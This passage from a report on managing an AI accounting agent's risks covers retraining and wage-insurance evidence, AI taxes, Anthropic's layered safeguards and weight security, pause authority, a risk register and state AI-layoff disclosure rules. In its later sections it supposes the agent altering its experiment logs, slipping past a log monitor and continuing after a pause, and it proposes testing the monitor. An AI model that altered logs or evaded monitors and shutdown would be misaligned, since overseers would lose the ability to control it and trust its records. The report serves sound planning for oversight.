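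Programmes that work with employers to train people for a particular industry have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reports earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent in randomised trials. J-PAL's *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* summarises the trials. The largest gain came from Year Up, which gave people aged 18 to 24 six months of training and a six-month internship. By the third year they earned $7,011 a year more than the control group, and the public gained $1.66 for every $1 it spent.

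These results have several limits as a guide to retraining bookkeepers. The programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation. Results also varied between providers, and one of the four in the WorkAdvance trial had no significant effect on earnings. Jacobs adds that such schemes may change who gets good jobs without creating more of them. Year Up prepared people for IT and finance, where AI now does much of the routine work.

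*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines publicly funded training between 2012 and 2024. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because they moved to less exposed work. The comparison group was similar people who had received only job-search help, so unmeasured differences in motivation could explain part of the gain. In an earlier version, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) noted that returns were highest when employers were short of workers. Retraining bookkeepers would therefore be much less effective in a recession, when firms are most likely to replace them.

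Wage insurance helps people who take a new job at lower pay. An American scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade pays those aged 50 or over up to half the difference for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000 a year could receive $4,000 a year. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) compares workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and total earnings over four years by about $18,000, or 26 per cent. The effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue more than paid for the scheme.

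This is unusually good evidence for a measure that costs the government nothing overall. But the scheme works by getting people into lower-paid jobs sooner, so those jobs have to exist. It also pays nothing to graduates who have never had a job, because they have no former wage to insure.

### Taxes, transfers and wider ownership

The company that makes the agent cannot prevent a fall in wages or tax revenue across an economy. It can publish its data, support legislation and give away some of its own shares, but only governments can change taxes and benefits.

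CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes several American proposals from 2026. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use and tax excess profits at 50 per cent, and the money could be spent on retraining. Another bill would tax AI companies by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models work with) they process, at a rate that rises with unemployment. This avoids having to prove that AI caused any particular job loss. But the rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, and a firm that used the agent to serve more clients would pay as much as one that used it to cut staff.

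A bill by Senator Ron Wyden would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. Unemployment might never reach that trigger, since the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected a rate of only 6 per cent even after rapid AI progress. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would also account for people who had stopped looking for jobs.

Wider ownership would give people income from AI whether or not they had a job. As an illustration, suppose the $8.1 billion in lost bookkeeping wages became profit, and a public fund owned a tenth of the companies that received it. If the companies paid out all of that profit, the fund would get $810 million a year, compared with the $450 million in tax that governments would lose. A government would first have to obtain the shares, which would be cheaper before the profits arrived.

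Even a simple tax can fail over how to use the money. A New York bill would originally have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, told the National Law Review (*New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026) that she dropped the tax because there was no good enough answer to where the revenue should go.

### Access, security and the power to stop

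For existential risk, a developer can limit who uses a model and for what, keep others from stealing it, and delay or stop the work. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for four layers of protection against misuse:

1. Access controls match the safeguards to the user, and only partners that the company has vetted get looser limits.
2. Filters check requests and answers as they happen.
3. Slower monitoring examines exchanges afterwards, using a cheap model first and a stronger one if something looks suspicious.
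4. Staff look for new ways round the safeguards and close them quickly.

Each layer of safeguards can catch what another misses, but only if it is running. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors for 11 months, so a company also has to check that its safeguards are on.

A thief with the model weights could run the model without any of these layers. Anthropic therefore planned to require more than one person to approve access to the weights, make permissions temporary, use research tools that never expose the weights directly, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Anyone setting a security standard should also specify which thieves it has to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard it then used, although an insider may have the easiest route to the weights.

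Someone needs the authority to stop a project at any hour, and the agent must not be able to continue elsewhere. The accounting company could rehearse by pausing all experiments without warning and timing how long the last one takes to stop. This wouldn't interrupt clients' bookkeeping because the company has separated the two products. A delay should also have a condition for ending it, such as the safety team being able to read most of the experiments again, because a six-month delay would achieve very little if nobody hired a reviewer during it.

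Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several American bills that would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither bill was law in mid-September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all just called for slower development, and President Trump had dismissed the idea.

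### Indicators, trigger levels and owners

A risk register is a table in which an organisation records each risk, how it is responding and what risk remains. For each risk, the organisation needs an indicator to watch, a trigger level that requires action, a person who must act, and a review date. It should set the trigger level before any results arrive, because managers who dislike a result can usually find a reason to wait for another before acting.

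A more sensitive trigger misses less harm but raises more false alarms. Suppose the firms in a trial normally hire about 100 trainees a quarter, and chance alone typically moves the figure by 10 either way. A trigger at 95 would go off in almost a third of ordinary quarters. A trigger at 80 would go off in only about one in 40, but the company would miss a real fall to 90 for a long time. The lower trigger is reasonable for a reversible harm such as lost trainee posts. For the experiments, where the company may get no second chance, it should choose a sensitive trigger and accept the interruptions.

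Here is a short register for the accounting agent. All its figures, dates and job titles are illustrative.

| Risk | Measures | Indicator and trigger | Owner | Next review | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers lose their jobs | Staged sales, longer notice, job-search advisers | Client firms dismiss over 1% of bookkeepers in a quarter: take no new clients | Head of sales | 31 March 2027 | 30,000 dismissals instead of 60,000 |
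| Firms stop hiring trainees | Training mode on by default, 2,000 paid placements a year | Trainee hires 20% below normal: double the placements | Head of product | 30 June 2027 | 140,000 posts still unfilled after five years |
| Wages and tax revenue fall across the economy | Publish data on time saved, support wage insurance | Labour's share of income falls by a point in a year: board reviews its policy | Chief economist | 30 September 2027 | Almost unchanged; governments must act |
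| People lose control of the experiments | Human approval, log monitor, rehearsed pause | People read under half the experiments: no new ones start | Head of safety | Monthly | Permanent if it happens; no reliable probability |
| Someone steals the model weights | Two-person approval, temporary access, fake weights | Any unapproved access: cut off all access | Head of security | Monthly | Less likely, but irreversible |

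The residual-risk column shows that the company's measures move much of the harm from experienced bookkeepers to beginners, which a list of measures would hide. Without the measures, the example had 60,000 dismissals and 120,000 posts that nobody filled. Staged sales halve the dismissals, but the same 180,000 jobs eventually go, so unfilled posts rise to 150,000. The placements restore only 10,000 of them. Shifting the harm this way may be reasonable, but the board should know that it is doing so.

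Someone outside an AI company should also know when its reviews are due, because a company that sets its own deadlines can move them. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed and poorer tests. The three-day delay was harmless, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it.

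### Outside checks on catastrophic risk

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers the company selects. Anthropic has also given employees more ways to report possible breaches of the policy. These checks are weaker than an audit by a regulator because Anthropic still decides what to publish. Still, METR's reviews show that outsiders can find faults in an argument even when they accept its conclusion.

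Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. The report must describe the systemic risks they assessed, their tests and safeguards, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The Code also generally requires independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. Regulators see far more than the public, which may get only a summary.

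In the United States, the Frontier Act would license independent organisations to assess AI companies' practices. WLRN listed the bill as still under consideration.

### Rules on disclosing job losses

Some American states now monitor AI's effect on jobs separately, by requiring employers to disclose when AI contributed to a layoff. The table is current as of early December 2026, except where it shows an earlier date.

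| Rule | Status | What employers report | Covers jobs left unfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | In use since 2025 | Whether AI is behind a mass layoff | No |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since 1 October 2026 | Whether AI or other technology contributed to a mass layoff | No |
| California SB 951 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Number and type of jobs, functions automated, kind of AI | No |
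| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026; unsigned in late August | Yearly estimates of people displaced or hired because of AI | Yes |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | AI-related layoffs | Sponsors mention changes in hiring |

New York's rule is the oldest of these, but Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that no New York notice had cited AI in the year after the state added the question. Nationally, employers publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. New York employers seem more likely to be avoiding the question than to have made no such cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

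Connecticut's rule covers every mass layoff under federal law, as Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) explains, so an employer there has to answer even if it thinks AI was a minor factor. California's SB 951 requires much more detail. According to the National Law Review's *California Expands Cal-WARN Notice Requirements for AI-Related Workforce Reductions*, the notice must carry a heading that identifies it as a technology displacement, and the state will publish quarterly summaries. Giella gives a start date of July 2027, but the National Law Review's *California Employers Should Note Recently Enacted AI-Related Employment Laws* gives 1 January and assigns the July date to a companion law on automated dismissals.

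SB 951 applies only to workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and a mass layoff generally means 50 or more people within 30 days. An accounting firm with 40 staff could replace all its bookkeepers without filing anything. The law also doesn't cover decisions to stop hiring, although a state report due by January 2028 may recommend covering them. California also has an AI-Unemployment Tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026), but graduates who have never had a job usually can't make a claim.

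The New York bill comes closest to measuring what the accounting agent would do. It would require all publicly traded businesses, and any others with more than 50 employees, to estimate how many positions they left unfilled because of AI. The maximum fine for not reporting would be $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which a large company could easily pay. In late August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

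Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the federal bill in November 2025. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) says that major companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills introduced in a year to measure or address AI's effects on work, and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An employer that bought the agent, lost a client and dismissed two bookkeepers in the same month may not know whether the agent caused the dismissals.

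### Assessments that change nothing

A company can fill in every column of a register without changing what it does. To test whether an assessment will affect its decisions, it can show the board invented results before the real ones arrive. These might forecast 18,000, 180,000 or 500,000 lost jobs, and report that the agent either altered its logs or left them alone. If the directors would launch on the same day in every case, no result can stop the project, and the company is paying for an assessment it doesn't intend to use.

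Each action in the risk register should have an owner with the authority to carry it out. "The company will monitor trainee hiring" doesn't specify who has to collect the figures or who can hold back sales if hiring falls. If the head of safety needs the head of research to approve a pause, the register should name the head of research as the owner, or the company should change the rule so that the head of safety can order a pause without that approval.

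The hardest failure to notice is a mitigation that improves only what is easy to count. A company might fund 500 retraining places and report that it filled them all, without asking how many people found work. It might report a year with no layoffs among its clients, while those clients hired no trainees. For the experiments, it might report that staff answered every alarm from the log monitor, when the monitor missed most of the altered logs. The company could test the monitor by planting altered logs and counting how many it flags.
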